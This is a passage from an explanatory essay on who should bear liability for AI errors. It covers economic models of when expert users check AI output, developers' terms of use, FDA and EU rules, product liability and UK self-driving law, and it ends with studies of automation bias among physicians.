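| 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | Check first |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0 | Check first |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0 | Operate unchecked |

Below 0.31, the tool is so poor that its recommendation isn't worth checking, so she uses the drug. Above 0.92, hallucinations are too rare to be worth looking for.

Harm can rise sharply when the tool's accuracy reaches the upper threshold. At an accuracy of 0.91, about 4.5 of every 1,000 patients suffer a harmful operation. At 0.92 the surgeon stops checking and the number rises to 20, although the tool has improved. She has good reason to stop, because she saves the cost of checking and no longer cancels operations that the tool recommended correctly by luck while hallucinating. The extra harm is an acceptable trade in the model because of the assumption that money can fully compensate the injured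 patients, which is much less plausible for a harmful operation than for a mishandled contract.

If the developer is liable instead, the surgeon in the example never checks. Even if she knew the tool had hallucinated, she would expect to gain 1 from operating and lose only 0.5 in reputation. She would operate whatever a check revealed, so she wouldn't check even if it were free.

This result depends on d, which covers how much she cares about her reputation and about the patient. If d is 3, she checks even when the developer pays, but she stops too early.

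| Who is liable | Accuracy range in which she checks, d = 1 | Same, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.31 to 0.92 | 0.40 to 0.95 |
| Developer | Never | 0.18 to 0.75 |

When d is 3, developer liability also makes her reckless with poor tools. Between 0.18 and 0.40, she checks and sometimes operates, although giving the drug would be better once the patient's losses are counted.

### Why a liable user may get a worse tool

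When the AI's accuracy is fixed, the case for making users liable looks strong, because a fully liable expert takes all the harm into account when she decides whether to check. De Chiara and colleagues next let the developer pay to improve accuracy, and assume that buyers can't observe how much the developer has spent.

If the expert is liable and can't see improvements to the tool's accuracy, the developer has no reason to spend money on them. They wouldn't raise the price, which depends on how accurate she believes the tool to be, and they wouldn't save the developer any damages, since the expert pays those. The expert foresees this and pays only for the technology's baseline accuracy.

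A liable developer invests in accuracy until further improvement would cost as much as it saves in damages. In the original example, where nobody checks once the developer is liable, each percentage point of accuracy saves the developer 0.01 in damages per use.

Policymakers therefore have to choose between better checking and a better tool. The choice depends on how accurate the tool already is, because a more accurate tool needs less improvement to make up for lost checking. At a baseline accuracy of 0.5, a liable surgeon who checks can expect a payoff of 0.25 when the tool recommends operating. If the developer is liable instead and the surgeon stops checking, the tool's accuracy has to reach 0.70 for the result to be equally good, counting the patient's losses but not the cost of the improvement. From a baseline of 0.8, accuracy has to rise only to about 0.86, and from 0.9 to about 0.91.

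De Chiara and colleagues prove a general version of this. User liability can be better than developer liability only if it gets users to check, and developer liability is always better once baseline accuracy is high enough. The best rule may therefore change over time, with users liable while a new kind of tool is unreliable and developers liable once it becomes reliable. Because AI is improving fast, a legislature that follows this advice might have to revise its rules often.

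Better human checking can also lead the developer to make a less accurate tool. Suppose the developer is liable and d is 3, so the surgeon sometimes checks. When she does, she catches 80% of hallucinations, so an extra percentage point of accuracy saves the developer only 0.002 per use instead of 0.01. If she gets better at checking, the developer saves even less, and it may choose a less accurate tool that she has to check instead of a more accurate one that she could trust. Some loss of accuracy is sensible, since there is little point in both of them working to prevent the same error. But the developer ignores the surgeon's time and reputation when it decides, so it may cut accuracy too far.

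The conflict disappears if everyone can see how accurate the tool is. Buyers who are liable will pay more for a better tool, which gives the developer a reason to improve it. De Chiara and colleagues find that user liability then gives the best result on both counts. Independent testing could therefore make user liability much easier to defend, but it has to measure accuracy on the user's own task. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer drafting a filing has no evidence about where her tool tends to fail on such work, and that a model's performance can change while its name stays the same.

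### Letting users off if they check

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the developer pays if the expert checked and the expert is liable if she didn't. In the original example, with d at 1, this rule makes the surgeon check at any accuracy up to about 0.94, provided a court can also see what she found and hold her liable if she ignored it. The developer also has some reason to invest, because it pays for the hallucinations that her checks miss.

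Under the compromise, she checks too often. Between 0.92 and 0.94, she checks only to avoid liability. Below 0.31, she checks and sometimes operates when she should use the drug, because the developer will pay if something goes wrong. Once the tool is so accurate that she stops checking, the developer is no longer liable and has no reason to improve the tool further.

A court may be able to see that the surgeon checked but not what she found. In the example, she then checks at any accuracy up to 0.95 and operates whatever the result, because checking has already shifted the liability to the developer. She would look conscientious to a hospital that records only whether she checked, but her checks would not prevent any harm. *From Process to Evidence* notes that a lawyer's certificate of having reviewed a machine-drafted filing has the same weakness.

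De Chiara and colleagues accept that this regime may be impossible to run or cost too much in litigation. They find that if courts can tell whether the expert checked, simple user liability can still be the best of the three rules only when courts can't see what she found and her reputation matters little to her. How courts and legislatures actually divide liability is a separate question, and they rarely know the value of m.

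### When checking uses up the time saved

The example assumed a low cost of checking, a tenth of the value of the operation. If the cost were above 0.48, a fully liable surgeon would never check, and she would follow the tool once its accuracy passed 0.6.

Lawyers may face costs that high and still have to check. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that their duties to be honest and not to mislead the court require them to verify AI output by hand. Any efficiency gain brings a correspondingly greater need to verify, so the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible.

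An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a lawyer takes ten hours to research and write a brief that cites 40 cases, or two hours with a chatbot. Confirming that the cases exist takes a minute per case, so she still saves more than seven hours. But if she spends twelve minutes reading each case to confirm that it supports the argument, checking takes eight hours and she saves nothing.

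Software can't yet reliably take over the slow part of checking. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested automated checkers on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs into which the researchers had inserted false citations. The best scored 68.8% on F1, a measure that combines the share of false citations a checker finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. All the systems had the most trouble with misrepresented content, such as a real case cited for a point it doesn't support.

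Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that Yuvaraj offers no new empirical evidence and that lawyers can use AI for the parts of a file where it helps. Yuvaraj calls the claim a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), and he doesn't say that lawyers should never use these tools. The argument seems strongest for legal research, where checking an answer properly can mean doing most of the research again. It is much weaker when the lawyer already knows the material. For example, a lawyer who asks a chatbot to shorten a letter she wrote can check the result in a minute.

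Yuvaraj's argument also makes it harder to call the user the cheapest avoider. A lawyer may be the only person who can check a brief, but if checking takes eight hours, preventing the errors at the source could be cheaper.

### Users who misjudge the tool

The model assumes that the surgeon is rational. She doesn't know exactly what the developer spent, but she correctly predicts how accurate the tool will be, and she never gets bored. Liability works less well if automation bias leads her to overrate the tool. Suppose its accuracy is 0.8 but she believes it is 0.95. Even if she is afraid of being sued, she stops checking because she thinks there are almost no errors to find, and the number of patients harmed rises from 10 to 50 per 1,000.

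*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) studies this mistake in a related model. If users judge the tool correctly, making them fully liable is best, because the price they will pay reflects the harm they expect. If they overrate it, the manufacturer can exploit their mistake and choose the wrong level of accuracy. Moving some liability to the manufacturer usually corrects this and, in some conditions, also makes users put in more effort.

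A more capable AI system may not help users who overrate it. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model workers who divide limited effort among projects. A more capable system improves the joint result when workers judge the AI correctly, but workers who overrate it can reduce their effort so quickly as the system improves that the joint result gets worse over some range of capability. Correcting their beliefs is then especially valuable.

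Users can be inattentive even when they know exactly how good a tool is. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, give a numerical example in which drivers of more autonomous cars have to step in less often but do so less attentively. The total cost to society is 50 without automation, 41 with a partly autonomous car and 39 with a highly autonomous one. If drivers bear all the harm, the manufacturer earns most from the partly autonomous car. Making the manufacturer pay gives it a reason to build the highly autonomous car, but also to raise the price so far that the quarter of drivers who don't foresee their own inattention won't buy it. By my calculation from their figures, the cost to society would then be 48, which is worse than leaving drivers liable.

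Colleagues also influence each other. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulated 400 users who could solve a task alone, accept an AI answer or verify it. When users could see their peers accepting answers unchecked, a measure of overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. Making verification visible reversed the effect.

The threat of liability also works only on people who would have to pay. De Chiara and colleagues assume that both sides can cover the harm in full. Using an earlier model, Hay and Spier (2005) found that when users can't cover the harm, they should pay what they can and the manufacturer should pay the rest. Similarly, if the surgeon's insurer pays for the harm and never raises her premium, she loses only her reputation when an operation goes wrong, and in the original example she stops checking.

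Many users are employees, so their employers' incentives matter as well. A hospital that is liable for errors might pay its doctors for accuracy, but *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of getting people to check grows without limit as the AI improves. Suppose a doctor uses an AI tool to read scans, and checking a result takes effort she values at $5 and catches 80% of errors. If the tool errs in 10% of cases, a bonus for each correct result has to be at least $62.50 to make checking worthwhile for her. If it errs in 1% of cases, the bonus has to be at least $625, and the hospital would have to pay it for nearly every scan.

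## What rules, contracts and warnings ask of each party

Economists can use models to recommend who should pay for an AI system's errors, but the developer usually sets the initial terms, in a contract that the user accepts when she signs up. Legislators, regulators and professional bodies then decide how much of that contract is enforceable and which duties it can't change.

### Terms of use

ChatGPT has long displayed a one-line reminder that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individual users outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, requires users to evaluate output for accuracy before they use or share it. Users also agree not to treat output as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice. They may not use output about a person for decisions that could have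 a legal or material impact on that person, such as those about credit, housing or medical care.

OpenAI promises little in return. It provides the service "as is", doesn't guarantee that output is accurate, and requires users to accept that they rely on it at their "sole risk". If OpenAI is liable anyway, it caps what it owes at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. For someone who paid $20 a month for that year, the cap is $240, however serious the harm. A business that accepts these terms must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues over the business's use of the service. These terms apply only as far as local law allows.

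The duty to check is easier to defend than the cap. A user knows what she will do with an answer and OpenAI usually doesn't, so she can better decide which answers need checking. But the cap applies even to errors that no user could have noticed. It also leaves OpenAI with little to lose from its users' claims, so its reasons to improve accuracy must come mostly from other sources, such as competition and its reputation.

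The duty is also the same for every user. OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13 if a parent agrees, so a child who asks about a medicine has the same duty to evaluate the answer as a pharmacist does. Under the conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose, the child will often not be responsible for missing an error, because she lacks the knowledge that responsibility requires.

OpenAI's *Business Terms* also make companies "solely responsible" for evaluating output and for every use of it. But in 2023, OpenAI promised to defend business customers, and pay their costs, if they were sued for copyright infringement over its output. The difference makes some sense, because a customer can look up a fact but can't inspect the training data. The promise also shows that a developer can accept liability for output when it wants to reassure buyers.

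A company can change its terms without changing its product. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* covers an earlier revision of OpenAI's terms on professional advice. OpenAI told the outlet that it hadn't changed how the model behaves. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer, called the revision "just a shift in liability" and doubted it would work as a legal defence. If the model behaves as before and users check its answers no more than before, the new wording prevents no harm. OpenAI's head of health AI replied that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice. If so, the revision may not have shifted much liability.

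### A US exemption that depends on the doctor's review

In American medicine, relying on the user's review can also free a maker from regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, clinical decision support (software that gives health professionals recommendations about a patient's diagnosis or treatment) is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets them in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

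1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart tracings and genetic sequences.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or gives her recommendations, without replacing or directing her judgment.
4. Its purpose is to let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

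Software for diagnosis or treatment that fails any of these criteria remains a device, and its maker may need FDA clearance before selling it. The thyroid program fails the first because it analyses ultrasound images. A program could be exempt if a radiologist instead typed in the nodule's size, shape and other features, and the program applied published guidelines to list options such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan. The distinction is sensible because the radiologist can check those options against the guidelines in a few minutes, but she can't verify a judgment that relies on patterns too subtle for her to see.

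To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language what the software is for, what inputs it needs, how it works, what data they used and how it performed in validation studies. They should also name any groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or varies widely, and the output should show when data are missing or unexpected. Together, these disclosures give the doctor much of the knowledge she needs for a real review. The endocrinologist might learn more about an exempt program's strengths and weaknesses than her hospital has told her about those of the thyroid program.

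The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The 2022 version treated heavy automation and time pressure as signs that software was replacing a professional's judgment (Crowell & Moring, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*). According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of that version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it imposed unnecessary conditions, some arguably without a basis in the statute. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment and that the agency's commissioner presented it as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

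The main relaxation concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Such software still fails the third criterion, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. The National Law Review notes that the FDA hasn't explained how it will decide when only one option is appropriate. The change could make automation bias worse, because a doctor only has to approve a single recommendation instead of choosing between several.

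Time-critical software didn't get the same relief. The FDA now discusses it mainly under the fourth criterion, reasoning that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation. For example, the FDA would not regulate a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from her weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it as a device.

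Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion. The agency reasons that urgency increases the bias because the user can't adequately consider other information, and it cites only a 2004 conference paper for this. The conclusion still seems right, but the FDA treats automation bias mainly as a problem of haste, even though the operators Bainbridge described had plenty of time and still couldn't keep watching a display on which little happened.

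#### What makers gain from the exemption

In its *Service Terms*, OpenAI tells clinicians who use ChatGPT for Healthcare to always verify its information and exercise independent judgment "without relying primarily or solely on the output". This closely resembles the fourth criterion. OpenAI also tells them not to use it to analyse medical images, heart tracings or genomic sequences, which resembles the first criterion. Both instructions are sound advice, but they probably also help OpenAI to argue that its product isn't a medical device.

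The exemption gives makers a reason to design software that doctors can really review, but also a reason merely to describe it that way, because eligibility under the statute depends on what the software is intended to do. Makers generally decide for themselves whether a product qualifies. The FDA says some may need to run usability tests, but it doesn't ask for evidence that doctors catch any particular share of errors. A company could write an excellent explanation of its method, sell the software to clinics where doctors have thirty seconds for each recommendation, and save the cost of FDA clearance even if nobody read the explanation.

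As a safeguard, Congress allowed the health secretary to bring a type of exempt software back under device regulation after finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

There is still a good case for the exemption. Doctors have long used textbooks and risk calculators without FDA clearance, and requiring clearance for all software that does similar work would keep useful tools from patients. One of the FDA's examples is an alert that two prescribed drugs interact. The doctor can look up the interaction quickly, and without the alert she might never think of it. The argument is weaker for a program that summarises a long patient record and recommends a treatment, because the doctor may have to read much of the record to find what it left out.

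The FDA doesn't extend this trust to patients. Software that gives treatment recommendations to patients or their caregivers is a device, although the agency chooses not to enforce the rules for some such products. OpenAI expects every user to evaluate what ChatGPT tells them about their symptoms, but the American exemption covers only software whose recommendations health professionals are expected to evaluate. A developer can argue that a general-purpose chatbot isn't a medical device, since the legal definition depends on intended use. The law firm Frier Levitt notes that the guidance doesn't directly address medical chatbots.

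### How the EU divides oversight

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, regulates the makers of high-risk systems even when the plan is for people to review those systems, and it requires makers to design them so that people can do so. High-risk systems under the Act include many medical devices and tools for decisions about jobs or credit.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, which is the Act's term for the developer, must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Oversight is meant especially for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other safety requirements, much as safety engineers use warnings for hazards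 that remain after design.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the AI Act requires a hospital that deploys a high-risk tool to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Besides assigning these reviewers, the hospital must monitor the tool and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities.

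These duties cover most of the conditions that van de Sande and colleagues list, but neither article mentions time. "Necessary support" might include it, though deployers remain free to organise their own resources, and a hospital could argue that this freedom extends to how many scans a doctor reads in an hour.

Article 14 names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. This is a weak requirement, because a provider could arguably meet it with a paragraph in the manual, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum rate for catching errors. Responsibility for the causes of the bias is also split awkwardly, because the provider decides how confident the output looks but the deployer controls the workload, and Article 26 doesn't mention the bias.

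The Act requires much more for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes face recognition programs. Two competent people must each verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm, if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive fields that the Act lists, such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless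 their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore use an unchanged 2027 version of the thyroid program indefinitely without these duties applying.

The same regulation weakened a staff training duty that covers AI systems of every risk level. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, and now they have to take measures to support its development. Lawmakers wanted to spare small companies the cost, but the change makes it easier for an employer to make a worker responsible for checking a tool she barely understands. People who use AI privately have no oversight duties under the Act because its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, as the German engineering association VDE notes.

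### Who pays under the EU's new product liability rules

The AI Act regulates providers and deployers but doesn't provide compensation for people injured by AI systems. National law and the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, govern compensation. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction in May 2026 changed from 9 December. Software now explicitly counts as a product, whether or not customers pay for it, with an exception for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

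Suppose a company starts selling the thyroid program in the EU in 2027. The program misses a visible cancer, the endocrinologist misses it too, and the delay harms the patient. She can sue the company without showing that it was careless, but she has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume it once she shows that it is likely, though the company can try to rebut the presumption.

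The company can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the endocrinologist, because under the directive a third party's act or omission doesn't lower a manufacturer's liability. It also can't limit its liability to the patient by contract. The patient's compensation therefore doesn't depend on who should have caught the error, though national law may let the company recover some of the money from the hospital or the doctor afterwards.

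The result can differ when the user is also the victim. When a man injures himself by following a chatbot's wrong advice about mixing cleaning products, a court may reduce his compensation, possibly to nothing, if he was at fault. Not checking the advice might count as fault. A duty to check can therefore reduce an injured user's compensation, whereas under the directive a patient loses none when a doctor fails to check.

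A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including labelling, instructions, reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users. One missed cancer doesn't prove a defect, since no screening tool finds every tumour. The company could also argue that it labelled the program for specialists who read every scan themselves, and that nobody was entitled to expect it to be safe without that check.

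The directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, limit that argument. According to them, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration. If courts apply this reasoning to AI, a maker that knows users will often approve output without much thought has to allow for that in its design. Once the AI Act's oversight duties in Article 14 apply, a breach of them could also help a claimant, because courts must presume a product is defective when it violates mandatory safety rules that protect against the harm in question.

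The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help the client of a lawyer who filed invented citations. Under its recitals, information isn't a product, so it is unclear whether a chatbot's wrong answer is defective software or bad information, like an error in a book.

Many countries were also slow to write the directive into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while five countries, including Spain and Portugal, had made no publicly known progress.

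### Warnings and safe design in the US

American law has moved in a similar direction on warnings, though less uniformly. The 1960s version of the Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's main summary of the law, which courts often follow, let a seller that gave a warning assume that users would read and follow it. A product that was safe if they did wasn't defective. The 1998 version rejects this and requires a maker to design out a risk when it reasonably can, if a warning would leave a significant part of that risk. FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* describes two court cases that applied the newer principle and advises companies that they can't rely on warnings alone.

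Warnings still help a maker in court. Michigan's *Revised Judicature Act of 1961* makes written warnings admissible as evidence if they gave foreseeable users notice of a risk. The act also imposes no duty to warn of a risk that should be obvious to a reasonably prudent user. As more people learn that chatbots invent facts, developers may argue that this risk has become obvious. But a maker could reasonably have removed some obvious risks, and users who know that some answers are wrong don't necessarily know which ones.

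A claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. For a chatbot, that could be a model that declines questions it can't answer reliably, as some current models often do. A developer could reply that such a model also gives fewer correct answers, and a court would have to weigh the errors avoided against the correct answers lost. The court might first have to decide whether a chatbot is a product, which American law hasn't settled.

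American courts apply a special rule to prescription drugs and medical devices, called the learned intermediary doctrine. The maker generally meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. This suits a drug with known side effects, because the doctor can weigh them for each patient, but it suits the thyroid program less well. An endocrinologist who has been warned that the program misses some cancers knows to be careful, but still doesn't know which scans it got wrong.

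### Professional duties

Lawyers and doctors have duties of their own that a software contract can't remove. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, she believes existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her claims. She can't defend herself by blaming a chatbot, because the rule makes her responsible for the inquiry. Her duty protects her client, but also the court and her opponent, who never agreed to accept the chatbot's errors.

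The American Bar Association's ethics committee told lawyers in Formal Opinion 512 (2024) that how much they must check an AI tool's output depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if she has already tested the tool's accuracy on a smaller sample. Lawyers must check court filings more closely, including every citation. Under the opinion, managers at law firms should also set clear policies on AI and train their staff, so a junior lawyer who misses an error isn't the only person with a duty.

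A doctor likewise owes her patient reasonable care, whatever software she uses. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. The advice refers to physicians who choose to use AI, but hospitals often make that choice for them.

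These professional duties are stricter than a chatbot's terms of use in that the doctor or lawyer may have to compensate other people. But they are more lenient about errors that careful checking would miss. A doctor isn't negligent if she misses a cancer that no reasonable doctor would have found, whereas OpenAI's terms put the risk on the user however carefully she checked. Courts can therefore use the standard of reasonable care to distinguish errors that a user could have caught from those she couldn't, provided that they apply it without hindsight.

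### Rules that relieve the user

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or the road. A company must answer to the regulator for how the car drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, generally can't be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or running a red light.

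She still has a narrower job, which is to be fit to drive and to take over within a set period if the car prompts her to. The car must give her enough time and be able to deal safely with the situation if she doesn't respond. Her immunity ends at the end of that period. The aviation rules that Elish criticises also give the pilot a set time to take over, but the British Act doesn't allow the company to make safety depend on the user meeting the deadline.

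Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays people the car injures, so they don't have to work out who was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full 2024 Act into force in the second half of 2027.

The Act does not protect the driver of a car that steers itself but needs her to watch the road. She is still legally the driver and is responsible for everything the car does. A manufacturer can therefore avoid the duties of a self-driving company by selling a system that requires constant attention, just as an American software company can avoid device regulation by relying on a doctor's review. Parliament tried to prevent one abuse of this by making it an offence to market a car in a way that could mislead people into thinking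 it can drive itself unmonitored.

Medicine has a few similar arrangements. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images, and its maker took out malpractice insurance to cover the program's mistakes. This addresses Price's worry about clinics without an ophthalmologist. The arrangement is easier for a program with one narrow task than for a chatbot that answers any question, because the maker can measure the narrow program's error rate and an insurer can estimate the cost.

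The table compares the main arrangements. The column on who answers for a miss gives the usual position, though a court could decide otherwise in a particular case.

| Arrangement | Who must detect errors | What means they get | Who answers for a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT under OpenAI's individual terms | The user | A reminder to check | Mostly the user, since OpenAI caps what it owes her |
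| ChatGPT for Healthcare | The clinician | Instructions to verify, plus whatever time and training her employer provides | The clinician or her employer if she was negligent |
| Exempt decision support in the US | The clinician | An explanation of the software's inputs, method and validation | The clinician or her employer if she was negligent, and possibly the maker |
| High-risk system under the EU AI Act, once the duties apply | Overseers whom the deployer appoints | Controls from the provider; training, authority and support from the deployer | The provider or deployer faces penalties for breaching its own duties; other laws decide compensation |
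| Defective software that injures a patient in the EU | The manufacturer, which must allow for foreseeable lapses by users | Control over the design and updates | The manufacturer pays the patient, and may recover some of the money from others |
| Filing in a US federal court | The lawyer who signs it | Legal databases and usually control over her own pace | The lawyer, and sometimes her firm |
| Self-driving car under the UK Act | The car and the company behind it | Control over the design, and a fallback if the user doesn't take over | The company answers to the regulator and the insurer pays victims; the user answers for driving offences after ignoring a request to take over |

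## Experiments on whether professionals notice AI errors

Many rules for professional users assume that a trained person reviewing an AI tool's output will usually notice errors. Researchers have tested this assumption mainly on doctors, often by putting errors in the AI's advice to see how far the doctors follow it.

### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical references. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations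 for three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, these errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The score depended heavily on the final diagnosis, which was worth up to 18 points, while each plausible alternative or correct piece of evidence earned one point. On the final diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%.

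These averages understate the effect of a single error because they include three cases with no errors. If the physicians in the flawed group did as well as the others on those three, they scored about 62% on the cases with errors, a drop of 23 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the bad advice.

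However, the trial had no group without AI. A physician who spotted a bad recommendation and worked out the case herself could still score lower than one given a good answer. Some of the gap therefore comes from the help the control group received, and the trial can't show how much worse bad advice is than no advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of this research, adds that every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether training helps. Untrained physicians might have done worse, but the trial does show that 20 hours of training didn't make these physicians immune to bad advice. The same researchers have since tested whether cues about accuracy help, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

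### How much experience helps

An earlier, much-cited experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023 found far larger effects. As Sánchez recounts, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the ratings up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

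Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also compared readers by experience. They gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and asked them to recommend a next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan. Each resident saw correct estimates for some cases and wrong ones for others.

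| Experiment | Readers | Correct answers when the AI was right | Correct answers when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

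Experience helped in both experiments, but when the AI was wrong, very experienced radiologists lost nearly half their accuracy while advanced residents were almost unaffected. The residents were still in training, so the difference probably has more to do with the task than with experience. The wrong estimates shown to the residents differed from the correct ones by a median of 41 percentage points, and the residents had a written list of findings to compare them with. A resident who knows what those findings usually mean can see that the estimate doesn't fit. A radiologist looking at a mammogram first has to decide what she is seeing, and the AI's suggestion may influence that decision.

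The early-stage residents had the same written findings but apparently couldn't use them as well. When the AI rated a cancer as low or intermediate risk, the share who recommended the right next step fell from 92% to 48%. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they lacked epistemic access. A hospital that assigns its most junior doctors to check a tool is therefore relying on the people least able to do it.

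A tool can also mislead by flagging nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. The readers found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked without the prompts, but only 39% when they had them. Because the same readers worked both ways, the study gives better evidence than the Qazi trial that an AI error can make a doctor do worse than they would with no AI. However, the study is small, and the researchers deliberately chose a set of images with many AI errors.

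Wrong advice from people seems to do similar damage. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice but attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert, and the physicians' accuracy fell about equally. Automation bias in medicine may therefore be partly ordinary deference to advice. If so, a hospital that adds a second specialist to check AI results should probably have her read the scan before she sees any other opinion.

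### Errors that the tool made itself

Some researchers use a working AI system and record what happens when it goes wrong, rather than planting errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing.

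In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side of the line. The AI moved an expert from wrong to right slightly less often, in 29 estimates. Even so, the experts' estimates became more accurate on average, with the typical error falling from about 14 percentage points to 12. The experts made half the estimates against a ten-second countdown. Time pressure didn't make them more likely to be misled, but their misled estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it.

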